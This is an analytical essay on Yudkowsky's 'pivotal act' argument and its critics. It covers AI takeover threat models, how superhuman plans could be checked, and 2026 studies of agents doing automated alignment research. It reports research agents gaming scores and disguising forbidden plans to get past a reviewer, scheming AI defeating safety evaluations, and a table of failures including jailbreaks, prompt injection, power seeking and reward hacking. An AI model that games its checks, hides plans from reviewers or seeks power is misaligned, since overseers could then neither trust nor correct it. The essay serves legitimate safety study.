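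Step 3 is the most disputed. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if the pivotal act didn't require superintelligence, people could do it now, and apparently they can't. He adds in Lethality 7 that the other AI builders do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as anyone who would want to stop them.

This shows that nobody can stop AI development with current political support. But AI itself might change that support. A government that ignored warnings one year might act on them the next, after an AI hacked into its ministries. One reader of the debate compared this to COVID-19, which changed officials' priorities without making them wiser. But Christiano wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the pandemic had lowered his confidence that humanity would rise to such a challenge, which he had put at 50-50 in 2019.

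Step 4 describes what would have to happen for people to survive, which Yudkowsky does not expect. It also assumes that a careful actor gets a powerful AI before a careless one uses theirs. If a careless actor is ahead, nobody gets the chance to perform a pivotal act.

### What "burn all GPUs" is for

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train and run most AI systems. In the dialogue with Ngo, the AI builds microscopic machines that copy themselves, work in the open air and do nothing except melt GPUs.

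He does not propose doing this. Such machines would have to find every GPU in a very complicated world without harming anything else, which would make them needlessly hard to align. He says he has a better act in mind but expects it to be just as far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can openly support. He uses burning GPUs as a public stand-in and calls it a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to stop somebody else from destroying the world six months or three years later.

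Yudkowsky also uses the pivotal act to test alignment proposals, asking how each would help to align a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. In his view, many proposals fail this test because either the system could not do anything so powerful or the method would not make it safe. He adds in Lethality 11 that developers could not practise through a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, since other people would notice.

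However, an overestimate can show only how much power would be enough. To conclude that any pivotal act needs a lethally powerful AI, Yudkowsky must also show that a much weaker system would not be enough. He supports this by calling his overestimate "mild", but readers cannot check that because he does not disclose the easier act. If the easiest act needed only a tenth as much power, a system that could perform it might be far safer than his example suggests.

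The example may also understate the difficulty. Factories would go on making chips after the existing ones were burned, so the AI would have to destroy the factories as well or leave machines in place to melt every new chip. An AI that polices the world for decades has more chances to go wrong than one that acts once and then shuts down.

Checking the AI's plan before letting it proceed would help if people could do it. In a later dialogue with Shah, Yudkowsky describes megabytes of instructions that tell tiny manipulators where to place trillions of atoms, and says no human could check what they would all do. Christiano replies in general terms that checking a solution is much easier than finding one in virtually every field of research. But engineers usually check a design partly by building and testing it. They could test the parts of a GPU-melting machine separately, but the first outdoor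 test of the whole machine might be irreversible.

Rohin Shah, the other participant in that dialogue, doubts step 5 for a different reason. Some safety measures raise the level of intelligence at which a misaligned AI becomes lethal, even though they don't solve alignment. For example, if an AI can only state plans and humans carry them out, a lethal plan has to be complicated enough that the humans don't notice what it does. Shah thinks there is a real chance that such measures would keep a misaligned AI from becoming lethal until it could perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky answers that the danger is in the plan itself, so a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous whoever uses it.

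### Which kind of "one" the argument needs

Step 4 requires someone to act early, which requires a lead, but a single project does not have to hold that lead alone. Three equally advanced laboratories could perform the act together if all three were careful and every careless developer was well behind.

The AI would have to be dominant or close to it, because the act has to succeed against everyone who resists, which could include chip makers, armies, governments and other AIs. A system that could melt every GPU on Earth despite their resistance would probably defeat them at whatever else it tried. It would need less power if fewer people objected. If most governments wanted the GPUs gone, they could send inspectors to the data centres, and the AI would only have to deal with the ones that refused.

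If the act succeeded, it would create a singleton for one function. Somebody, human or machine, could then stop any AGI project anywhere, even if existing governments kept all their other powers.

### Whether power for one purpose stays limited

Christiano calls the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He thinks aligned AI systems can shorten the dangerous period in ordinary ways. They can speed up alignment research, demonstrate the risk convincingly, and use up the opportunities a hostile AI might have exploited to grow. None of these has to be decisive by itself. In his view, searching for a single decisive act leads to unrealistic stories about the future and bad advice for AI laboratories.

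A defender of the concept can accept the whole list and still ask how the danger ends. One participant in the 2022 discussion argued that many helpful-sounding plans, even combined, do not end the "acute risk period", the time in which somebody might still build a lethal AI. Whether many modest contributions could add up to enough depends mainly on what weaker AI systems can do. But it is reasonable to ask how the danger ends, and Christiano's three examples give only part of an answer, because better alignment research does not help if the careless developer doesn't use it.

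Christiano's objection about power is harder to answer. In many of Yudkowsky's examples, a laboratory gains overwhelming force and then uses it for one limited policy, such as restricting powerful computers. The same force would let the laboratory dictate a new world order. Christiano thinks existing states would rightly see this as a threat to their existence. He believes Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world in secret, and how strongly governments would react if they found out.

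Johannes Mayer (2023), in *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are*, objects that many people hear "pivotal act" and imagine somebody using AGI to seize the world. He discusses an act without a "monolithic control structure", based on the idea of omniscient machine-learning researchers. If everyone able to build a lethal AI fully understood what it would do, hardly anyone would want to build it, so no one would need to rule over others to prevent it.

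This shows that a pivotal act, as defined, need not make anyone a ruler, but it does not remove the concern about the act Yudkowsky uses as his benchmark. Machines that can find and melt a chip in any building can also reach the people inside, and a general watching the machines spread could not tell whether their owners were targeting the chips or the people.

Defenders of pivotal acts want the act to settle as little as possible. Arbital lists preventing hostile superintelligences as a potential pivotal act and adds that in the "nice case" the prevention is only temporary. In a comment on *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, a supporter of pivotal acts wrote that it would be a massive catastrophe to lock in humanity's current, flawed understanding of what is good. On this view, the act should end the immediate danger and leave people free to decide slowly about the rest of the future.

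That division is attractive, but somebody has to decide when the emergency is over. No one could force a laboratory that had stopped every rival to give up its power. Good intentions at the start would not guarantee that it did, because its staff and owners might change during the years of alignment work. A limit on the act would be much more believable if the laboratory did not control the AI alone.

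Christiano also thinks ordinary political influence has a better chance than a pivotal act. Getting governments to restrict dangerous AI would be an unusual success by historical standards, but he gives it much better odds than Yudkowsky gives human survival. A pivotal act needs several things to go right. As an invented example, suppose a laboratory has a 10% chance of aligning a powerful AI in time, a 50% chance of completing the act if it does, and a 50% chance that no government stops it first. The plan then has a 2.5% chance of success. A policy with a 5% chance would probably fail too, but it would be twice as likely to succeed.

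Yudkowsky could reply that the real chance of the policy is far below 5%, and nobody has a good way to measure either figure. But his own pessimism about alignment makes his plan look worse, because it lowers the chance that anyone could carry out the act safely. MIRI's current call for an international halt to developing frontier AI systems and superintelligence fits this reasoning better than the 2022 list does.

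### The cost of planning such an act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch had argued before the list came out that merely intending to perform a pivotal act does harm. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), he considers an organisation that plans to shut down all other AGI projects by force. It might destroy its competitors' data, send tiny robots to wreck their hardware, flood the media with campaigns against them or threaten them.

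Such an organisation would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an opponent. Other institutions would not trust them, and the staff would stop trusting each other as their numbers grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could defend itself. Critch thinks rival laboratories would also notice and race harder, partly to keep some control over the future and partly because they feared for their own safety. That fear would lead them to take more risks.

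Critch says dozens of people have made this argument to him. AGI could kill everyone. If the first group to build it safely lets other projects continue, one of those will probably kill everyone. Therefore the first group should use its AGI to destroy the other groups' hardware. Critch more or less accepts the first two statements but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a company close to AGI will already have developed other startling abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had not believed they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

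Critch thinks humanity should be able to shut down runaway AI in an emergency by destroying hardware, for instance with electromagnetic pulse devices that ruin electronics without an explosion. But he objects to AI companies being the ones who plan to build and use this technology.

Critch developed the alternative in a second post, later in June 2022. He agreed with Yudkowsky that no weak act would be enough, but argued that if any single act that is strong enough is also unsafe, no single actor should attempt one. He proposed a "pivotal process", in which many institutions and states each make part of the change. In his example, the internet becomes far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. One company that imposed all this would be performing a pivotal act, but if several states and companies each designed, built or installed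 a part, the world could reach the same result piece by piece and correct mistakes on the way. Critch admitted that this would require solving a great many coordination problems.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that the plan sounded less frightening only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and decide when to fire. He asked what would happen to countries that refused, who would control any force used against them, and how anyone could be sure this authority would stay friendly. He said he had chosen the blunt phrase "burn all GPUs" to be honest about how frightening such plans are.

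Critch's questions are fair, but they also apply to his own plan. His network and the GPU-melting machines would both give somebody the power to override every other builder of AI. They differ in how many parties have to agree before that power exists. A network that ten governments each have to approve is slower to build and may never be finished, but it is also harder for one person to use for something else.

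Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to treating pivotal acts as shameful. He argued that even a 10% chance that survival will require a pivotal act is reason to avoid a taboo, which would stop people from thinking about such acts until they had to improvise. He also worried that extra steps and committees would slow down the most careful project, which he expects to be behind less careful ones already. His preferred act resembles Arbital's example of the fifty researchers. Thousands of fast-running copies of the best human thinkers would watch the world's AI projects and intervene only where one became dangerous.

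Bensinger estimated that if anything saves the future, there is about a 2–5% chance that it will be a pivotal process. The person arguing with him gave roughly the same figure for deliberately planned pivotal acts. Neither offered a calculation, so the figures are mainly evidence of how differently two informed people could see the same choice.

Another commenter thought the dispute unimportant, because an organisation with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do, and the AGI would correct any bad plan. This may be true once such a system exists, but Critch is worried about the years before, when rivals cannot know whether the organisation's AI will be aligned and can only judge its leaders' stated plans for it.

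### One event or many forces

Two days after the list appeared, LessWrong writer Raemon complained in the post on what pivotal acts mean that people were using the term for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. He thought the narrow meaning was worth keeping because a project can easily seem relevant to survival without making much difference to it.

A commenter partly defended the looser use, arguing that a delay can be pivotal if somebody has a plan for the time it gains. If researchers had a method that was sure to work after six years, a six-year delay would be enough. Otherwise the act has to allow as much delay as people turn out to need, which is how the commenter understood Yudkowsky's examples. Raemon replied that people who called a delay pivotal usually had no plan for the time gained, and that several had been surprised to hear they needed one.

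The definition annoyed some readers. One objected that the Arbital entry attributes the usage to "AI alignment researchers", as though a whole field had agreed on it, when it probably came from half a dozen people talking at MIRI's office. Another suggested a term so dull that no one would stretch its meaning, such as "gigayear benefit".

The first reply under Raemon's post went further and recommended dropping the concept. Its writer thought the concept created an artificial gap between pivotal acts and everything else, and that it encouraged people to look for heroic deeds. A nuclear power station is safe because engineers have added protection at many points, so that one failure does not lead to the next. An armed team could have prevented the Chernobyl disaster by storming the control room, but nobody would design a power station to depend on such a rescue.

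The commenter preferred to think about "steering forces". Customers may want AI systems that do as they are told, engineers may find that alignment methods help them build better products, and professional culture may turn against recklessness. The world could then move gradually onto a safer path without any single event that anyone at the time would recognise as decisive. The commenter did not claim that these forces would be enough.

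A defender replied that AGI is a new kind of event, so the rarity of heroic solutions in the past is weak evidence about it. The defender expected humanity to die unless someone deliberately used new technology to stop AGI from spreading. The defender also argued that a general rule that complicated problems have gradual solutions cannot identify the exceptions, and that anyone who relies on it too much will die when an exception occurs.

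Both general arguments are weak, because they compare AGI with very different things. The owner of a power station can fit every valve, but no one owns all the world's AI developers. Still, the novelty of AGI does not show that a single act would work better than many smaller measures. *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) traces much of the disagreement to a deeper one about whether AI will become dangerous suddenly or through rapid but continuous progress. If progress is continuous, there will be somewhat useful and somewhat dangerous systems that people can learn from.

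A comment under that essay proposes keeping the world in a state where no single AI can ever kill everyone. No careless developer could then build a lethal AI, so a pivotal act would be unnecessary. Another commenter said this would require defences against nanotechnology, engineered plagues, attacks on the power grid and attempts to trick countries into nuclear war, each ready before an uncontrolled AI could strike. Some of these defences may be harder to build than the weapons. Armed forces would also have to trust an AI with the computers that control nuclear weapons, which they might refuse to do. The proposal therefore replaces one very demanding act with many tasks, most of which have to succeed.

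### If several projects arrive within weeks of each other

Since 2023, the leading public models have held first place for a median of about seven weeks. A gap that short would strengthen the first two steps of Yudkowsky's argument, because there would be more potential destroyers of the world and less time to deal with them. But the argument also requires one early actor to stop the others, and a short lead would make that harder.

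A pivotal act takes time to prepare and carry out. If it takes two months and the next developer is three weeks behind, the act comes too late unless that developer is also careful. The act would also have to overcome stronger resistance, since machines that could melt chips guarded only by humans might fail against chips guarded by an AI of nearly equal ability. A rival that noticed the preparations would also have a strong reason to strike first or begin a pivotal act of its own.

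Fear of a rival's pivotal act could also make the race worse. The forum post *Claim* describes a simple game between two equally capable developers, each of which decides whether to pursue AI aggressively. Its author had software do the algebra and did not check the results carefully, but an example with invented numbers shows how the game works. Suppose any developer who races has a 50% chance of killing everyone, an outcome both developers value at −1. Being first with a friendly AI is worth 0.5, and seeing the other developer do it is worth 0, the same as nobody racing. If both race, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives one developer's expected result.

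| This developer's choice | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −0.5 |
| Race, if the winner stops everyone else | −0.25 | −0.375 |
| Race, if the winner stops nobody | −0.25 | −0.69 |

If the other developer holds back, it is better to hold back too, with or without a pivotal act. If the other races and nobody plans a pivotal act, holding back is still better, because a second racer adds a second chance of killing everyone. But if the winner will stop everyone else, only one AI will ever run, so joining the race adds no danger and gives the developer an even chance of winning. Each developer therefore races if it expects the other to. The example supports Critch's worry. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because when both developers race, the chance that everyone dies is 50% with a pivotal act and 75% without one.

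Developers who are level with each other could also act together. Yudkowsky's account to Ngo allows for this, since he imagined a few actors jointly deciding not to scale up their systems. Three equal laboratories might agree to pause and use their AIs to help governments stop everyone further behind. Each would have to believe that the other two had stopped, and they would have only weeks to arrange this, so they would need most of the arrangements in place beforehand. Such a plan would be much closer to Critch's process, or to a treaty, than to a single laboratory burning GPUs.

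Even in a close race, therefore, somebody with enough authority still needs to stop every careless builder. But Yudkowsky's case for having one developer's AI do this holds only if that AI can gain an overwhelming advantage within weeks. A few weeks could be enough if AI research has sped up as sharply as Yudkowsky and Byrnes expect. Otherwise, a developer that tried it alone would probably start a fight with its nearest rivals.

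## The claim that weak AI systems cannot prevent strong ones

Nobody would have to run an overwhelmingly powerful AI if a harmless one could do the same job. Yudkowsky has heard many proposals to use AI only for some task that sounds safe. In Lethality 5 he says that almost all of them fail for one of two reasons. Either the task takes powerful thinking, so the AI is not harmless, or doing the task would not stop Facebook AI Research from destroying the world six months later. He gives the example of a sponge, which does nothing dangerous but would leave other people's AIs as dangerous as before.

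He calls this the "safe-but-useless" trade-off. A company that sells only weak systems has made its own products safe, and if every company did so for ever, there would be no dangerous system to prevent. Lethality 5 therefore relies on the expectation that somebody will build something stronger. Leading models have succeeded one another quickly since 2023, which makes that easy to believe.

### Three conditions in conflict

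Lethality 7 goes further and says that no "pivotal weak act" exists. Such an act would have to meet three conditions at once:

- the AI that carries it out is passively safe, or harmless because it is weak;
- the act stops every other developer from building a lethal AI;
- people cannot already do it without the AI.

Any two of these conditions are easy to meet together. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is harmless and does something people can't, but it doesn't stop anyone from building a strong AI. A superintelligence that melted every GPU would stop everyone, and no human could do it, but it would be dangerous. A worldwide ban on advanced chips might stop everyone without any dangerous AI, but governments could introduce one today if they agreed to. Yudkowsky requires that the task be beyond what people can already do because people who could already solve the problem would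 not be waiting for an AI to help.

He argues that any act strong enough to defeat unwilling and equally capable rivals must come from an AI that can work out things people were not close to working out, and he expects such an AI to be dangerous. He gives the example of a proposal that would fail, which is to set GPT-4 loose on Twitter to argue about everything in a scientifically literate way. He says that would be "cool", but Facebook's lab would continue its work. An act that did stop Facebook would also have to stop some open-source group a year later.

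Yudkowsky does not prove that weak AI systems cannot prevent strong ones. He says there is no reason why a pivotal weak act should exist, and adds in Lethality 11 that people have looked for one without success. The failed search is only modest evidence, because only a small community searched, and it did so before anyone knew what the AI systems of the following years would be good at.

The argument also depends on what "cannot do" means, because a task can be beyond humanity's reach without requiring a mind that people can't follow. People can't design a nanosystem because they don't know how. They also can't repair every serious flaw in the world's important software, but only because there are too few skilled programmers. An AI with ordinary programming skill could make those repairs if it ran fast and in many copies, and a programmer could understand each repair.

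Repairing software would not stop a rival laboratory, so it is not a pivotal act. Yudkowsky could also answer that a hundred thousand tireless programmers are dangerous as a group even if none of them is a genius. The attack on Hugging Face by hundreds of agents in July 2026 gives this answer some support.

### Whether useful abilities stay narrow

Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting a useful AI to be dangerous is Lethality 8, his argument that the best methods for solving the problems people want solved will also solve problems they don't want solved. For example, nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because whatever it learns about driving red cars works for blue cars too. In Lethality 9, he concludes that the builders of a pivotal system must run it at a level of capability where it could kill everyone, and rely on having designed it not to.

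In spring 2026, the LessWrong author lc compared each item on the list with the AI systems of the time. lc, who is not an alignment researcher, agreed with most of the list but thought Lethality 8 had turned out to be wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions of dollars on automatically scored practice tasks for particular kinds of work. When they spend more on programming tasks, their models improve much faster at programming than at anything else. If skills carried over as easily as from driving red cars to driving blue ones, a company could train its models on cheap mathematics problems and they would become good at legal work at no extra cost.

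According to lc, developers could use this unevenness to train AIs for work that makes later systems safer. An AI could learn to notice when another model is cheating, check whether models describe their own actions accurately, or provoke worrying behaviour so that researchers can study it. But companies would have to choose to do this, and lc admits they may not have the right incentives.

Several commenters defended Yudkowsky. One pointed out that programming is a skill people should not want AIs to have, since it speeds up AI development, while nobody knows how to make a model equally good at alignment research. The same commenter said that Yudkowsky's claim is about AIs that can do alignment research or help with a pivotal act, and that he never denied that a chess program can be good at chess alone. The only known way to make a model much better at alignment research or pivotal acts,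 the commenter said, is to make it better at almost everything. For example, models that companies train to be good software engineers also become better lawyers.

Another participant mostly sided with lc, and had come to expect AGI slightly later after seeing how little of what OpenAI's o1 and o3 learned from heavy reinforcement learning carried over to other fields. The commenter who had defended Yudkowsky then suggested that the strengths of models within a generation depend on what the developer trained for, but that nearly every skill improves from one generation to the next, which fits both sides' observations.

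If that is right, Lethality 8 describes AI progress over a decade better than it describes any single year. Whether a weak AI can help depends on the order in which it gains skills. A model might improve at everything and still become useful for safety work before it could take over the world. Some dangerous skills will come early because they are close to useful ones. A model that can find software flaws to repair them can also find them to break in, so programming and hacking do resemble the red and blue cars in Lethality 8's example. But companies have much less reason to train a model to manipulate people or plan a coup.

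AI could also become useful for building powerful systems before it becomes useful for aligning them. Companies can most easily train models on tasks that a computer can score. Much of AI development consists of such tasks, but the hardest questions in alignment can't be scored automatically. The commenter who defended Yudkowsky therefore expected AI to speed up the building of powerful systems more than the work of aligning them. Someone else replied that automated safety research had already published stronger results than automated capabilities research, partly because its experiments need less computing power and so allow more attempts. The answer was that these results were not typical of the work needed to align a superintelligence.

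### Large projects made of small tasks

Even an AI with the right skills needs practice, and according to Lethality 11, it could not practise a pivotal act. A developer can let a model fail at a programming exercise a million times, but a million failed attempts to build nanotechnology would be too expensive. The AI would have to learn on cheap, safe tasks and then attempt a far larger one for the first time. Its good behaviour would also have to carry over to that larger task.

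Christiano thinks this misdescribes how AIs will do large projects. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* he expects developers to train AIs on smaller tasks that give quick feedback, and then to combine those abilities in big collaborations that involve many people at first and fewer over time. Engineers similarly learn to build bridges by doing calculations, testing steel beams and working under experienced bridge builders, without first having many bridges collapse.

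This prediction was among those in Christiano's essay that most impressed lc. By 2026 companies were training models on huge numbers of short tasks, and the first big gains in science and engineering seemed to be coming from people working closely with AIs that use tools. lc thinks this widens the range of safe acts, because people stay involved for a time and the real work resembles the tasks the AIs trained on.

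One commenter doubted that people would stay involved for long, because the companies are racing and AI works much faster than people do. That worry seems fair for the later stages. The bridge comparison is also limited, since a bridge made of sound beams can still collapse if they fit together badly, and there may be only one chance to assemble all the parts of a pivotal act. Still, dividing a project into a thousand pieces lets people check each one for problems.

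### Checking a plan that nobody could have written

In Lethality 30, Yudkowsky argues that people can't reliably check a powerful AI's plan before carrying it out. If they couldn't have made the plan themselves, he reasons, it must depend on something the AI knows and they don't, so they can't work out all its effects from their own knowledge. He adds that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that field.

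lc thought this plainly wrong and gave an example from security research. Current models were much better at it than lc was. They could read the whole code of a new application and test dozens of unusual cases before lc had sat down with a coffee. Yet they did almost nothing that lc could not have understood with an explanation. Much of their advantage came from working fast and never getting tired.

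The example refutes Yudkowsky's last sentence as he wrote it, because an AI can be far better than a person at a job and still do it in a way the person can follow. It is a weaker answer to the worry behind the sentence, because a programmer can confirm that an AI's repair closes a security hole and still overlook another hole that the repair opens. As one commenter pointed out, people might be able to understand the design of a GPU-melting machine in principle and still need months or years to be sure that it would not also attack humans or the AI's off-switch.

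Christiano says that checking a proposal is usually easier than inventing one, and he suggests that other AIs could help with the checking. Developers could keep training until they find an AI that raises convincing objections to other AIs' proposals. He argues that this would not depend on the critic's goodwill, because the training selects for good objections.

A LessWrong reviewer of Christiano's essay agreed that checking is easier and that Yudkowsky fails to acknowledge it, but doubted that people could make a hard argument safe by checking it in small pieces. Checking in pieces works for a mathematical proof, which can be read line by line. But an informal argument may use a new way of thinking that the reader has to learn first and can't learn from any single piece. The reviewer also warned that a critic could work well for years and then fail at the one moment that mattered.

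The answer depends on the plan. People can check a mathematical proof or a security fix much more easily than a machine that acts once, everywhere, and cannot be recalled. This is a reason to prefer many modest uses of AI over one pivotal act, if modest uses can achieve enough.

### AI that works on alignment

Christiano is thinking mainly of modest help with alignment research. He expects AIs to suggest ideas, spot problems and propose improvements well before they can double the pace of AI research. Because they are fast and cheap, they should be valuable even while they understand less about the world than people do. He also guesses that they will be better at research than at manipulating people, because developers train them for research, build tools for it and let many of them work on it together.

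He concedes that none of this removes the problem. If people can't solve alignment, it isn't obvious why AIs could. He also withdrew a remark that AIs would make human contributions to alignment obsolete at this early stage.

Anthropic has begun to test the idea. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether language models could help align their successors, and how alignment could keep up with the models' rapid improvement. The agents in the study worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model to supervise it, a problem that resembles humans supervising an AI smarter than they are. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the agents did better than human researchers.

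A larger study followed in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small, publicly available models.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives up a true answer because the user believes something else |
| Jailbreaks | Obeys a harmful request that someone has disguised to get past its safeguards |
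| Prompt injection | Follows an instruction hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful steps to gain an advantage it does not need |
| Deception | States something under pressure that conflicts with what it privately treats as true |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
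| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

Five agents worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature and the other agents' results, chose a method, described it in a short paper and trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result on three to five public tests. The agents could see their scores but not the test questions, and were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model. The program also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

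For all ten failures, the best method also improved the model on another test that the agents did not know about. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and, in most cases, when an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each, and Chen and colleagues then carried out the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one, while the humans closed 20%. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not affect how well they did.

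The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans had to submit an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated it. If chance typically moved a score by three points, the best of 150 equally good methods would score about eight points too high on average. That is far too little to explain the difference on deception, but the humans' lack of second attempts might explain much of it. The researchers cost $150 an hour and an agent about $4, so in practice the agents will usually get more attempts.

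In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This comes closest to Christiano's hope that each AI will help to align the next. But Sonnet 5 and the early version were almost equally capable, and Sonnet 5 had been optimising for the same audit that produced the score.

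These agents could not have killed everyone, and they did useful alignment work, which is evidence for Christiano's view of the order in which AI skills arrive. Yudkowsky's objection in Lethality 5 still applies, because a better way of removing deception has no effect on a developer who doesn't use it. But the methods take little time and Chen and colleagues have published their code, so a developer who would never spend a year on safety might spend half an hour applying them.

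### From known failures to unknown ones

People already knew how to measure the ten failures, which may not be true of the most dangerous ones. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not carry over to research without clear scores. They did not test whether the improvements survive long further training on other tasks. Some failures have no test yet because they are new or were too minor in weaker models to deserve one, so an agent that works by improving a score cannot address them. Others may appear only after an AI has been working for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

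The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score. A few disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from cheating, but they note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute think that such a programme could fail even if every agent were honest (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026). *Automated alignment is harder than you think* considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps people judge whether the next one is safe. It defines an unsafe AI as one that is "scheming", or secretly pursuing an aim of its own. Since nobody can safely give a powerful AI a real chance to do serious harm, researchers must rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these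 reveal about the powerful AI. They have no known answers to check that judgement against, and it may be wrong in systematic ways.

Training agents to satisfy human reviewers would make this worse, because the remaining errors would be the ones reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that a person wouldn't, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model that it is being tested. And some arguments for the safety of a superintelligence may be too strange for people to follow, which is close to what Yudkowsky says about plans in Lethality 30.

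Combining the evidence from many studies is also difficult. Suppose that each of ten studies has an even chance of missing a scheming AI. If the studies are independent, all ten will miss it about once in a thousand cases. But if they all rest on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and all fail when it is false, the chance that all ten miss the scheming AI is at least 10%. Studies by copies of one model are likely to share such assumptions, and a human might have to read hundreds of these studies.

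In most sciences, later experiments would expose these errors, but in alignment, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, the experiment that exposes them may be the release of the misaligned AI. They do not claim that automated alignment is impossible, but they say the two main approaches to getting agents to make this sort of judgement reliably still have unsolved problems. One is to train agents on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over, and the other is to split a hard judgement into parts people can check.

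There is little independent evidence on open-ended research, but it supports the same conclusion. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, the AI Security Institute and elsewhere, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question.

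Two papers are a very small sample, and neither result will hold for long if models keep improving at their recent pace. Together with Anthropic's study, they suggest that in mid-2026 AI agents were good at research that somebody had already worked out how to score, which does not yet include deciding whether a superintelligence is safe.

### Adding up partial measures

Even if no weak AI can end the danger, several might still reduce it. Christiano gives three examples of how, which are better alignment research, convincing demonstrations of the risk and fewer openings for a hostile AI. lc adds a fourth, helping people reason and coordinate better. lc also complains that talk of pivotal acts makes readers overestimate how powerful an AI must be to help. Persuading a government, or building a slightly better AI that is also aligned, takes different skills from killing everybody.

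Yudkowsky expects little from such contributions. In Lethality 26 he imagines that DeepMind looks inside a medium-strength AI, discovers that it is planning to kill everyone and refuses to run it. DeepMind would still not know how to build a stronger AI without such plans, and Facebook's lab would destroy the world two years later. He assumes that Facebook and the world's governments would learn of the discovery and change nothing, which is possible but not certain.

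An example with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. Suppose there is a 20% risk each year that somebody's AI kills everyone. Over five years, the risk is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. If each of lc's four measures cuts the yearly risk by 30%, it falls to 20% × 0.7⁴, or 4.8%, and the five-year risk falls to 22%. Together the measures make survival more likely than not, even though none of them is pivotal.

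According to Lethality 4, however, more actors become able to destroy the world as time passes. If the reduced annual risk therefore doubles each year, it reaches 77% in the fifth year, and the cumulative risk over the five years is 90%.

| Yearly risk | Total over five years |
|---|---|
| 20% every year | 67% |
| 4.8% every year, with four measures | 22% |
| 4.8% at first, then doubling each year | 90% |
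| The same, with two more measures added each year | 21% |

In the doubling case, the risk returns to about 19% in the third year, so the four measures delay the danger by roughly two years. Yudkowsky sees most safe uses of AI as delays of this kind. But two more measures that each cut the risk by 30% would roughly halve it, cancelling one doubling. If people could add two every year, the total would stay near 21%.

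The calculation favors the measures by assuming that each is equally effective for every developer. If a fifth of the original risk comes from a developer who ignores them all, the yearly risk falls only to 7.8%, and the total risk over five years is about a third even without any doubling. New measures may also overlap with old ones and achieve less, but AI could help people find new measures faster. The dispute is therefore about whether the risk stays bounded, which Lethality 7 does not settle by showing that each measure is too weak on its own.

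### When several developers are equally capable

The claim about weak systems does not depend on one AI being dominant. A harmless AI could not stop a single developer who was far ahead, and it could not stop ten developers who were a few weeks apart either. If anything, the claim is stronger with several capable rivals, because stopping nine of the ten would not be enough and each could use its own AI to resist.

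A singleton, an authority that could already shut down any laboratory, might need only a weak AI to stop others from building a strong one. The AI would help find hidden data centres, and the authority would supply the force. Yudkowsky's claim that weak systems cannot prevent strong ones therefore assumes that nobody has such power yet.

Yudkowsky also considers only one system and one act at a time. He may be right that no single act anyone has proposed for a weak system would be enough. But several capable developers would provide several sources of protective measures, and an alignment method that takes few resources can spread among them as quickly as a new capability does. Many weak systems and the people who use them could together hold the risk down, even though none of those systems could stop a single rival. Yudkowsky is right that safety requires a dangerous AI only if the risk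 grows faster than all of this work can reduce it.

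## Stopping development by international agreement instead of by an AI

Governments could also keep the risk from growing by banning everyone from building stronger systems. If they succeeded, nobody would need a dominant AI or a pivotal act, because inspectors, courts and, if necessary, armies would enforce the ban. Lethality 4 allows for this, since its time limit would no longer apply if hardware and software progress both came to "complete severe halts across the whole Earth", as the version on MIRI's website puts it. MIRI's main goal is now a halt of that kind. Considering such a halt helps show how much of Yudkowsky's argument depends on the limits of weak AI and how much on the limits of politics.

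### MIRI's change of course

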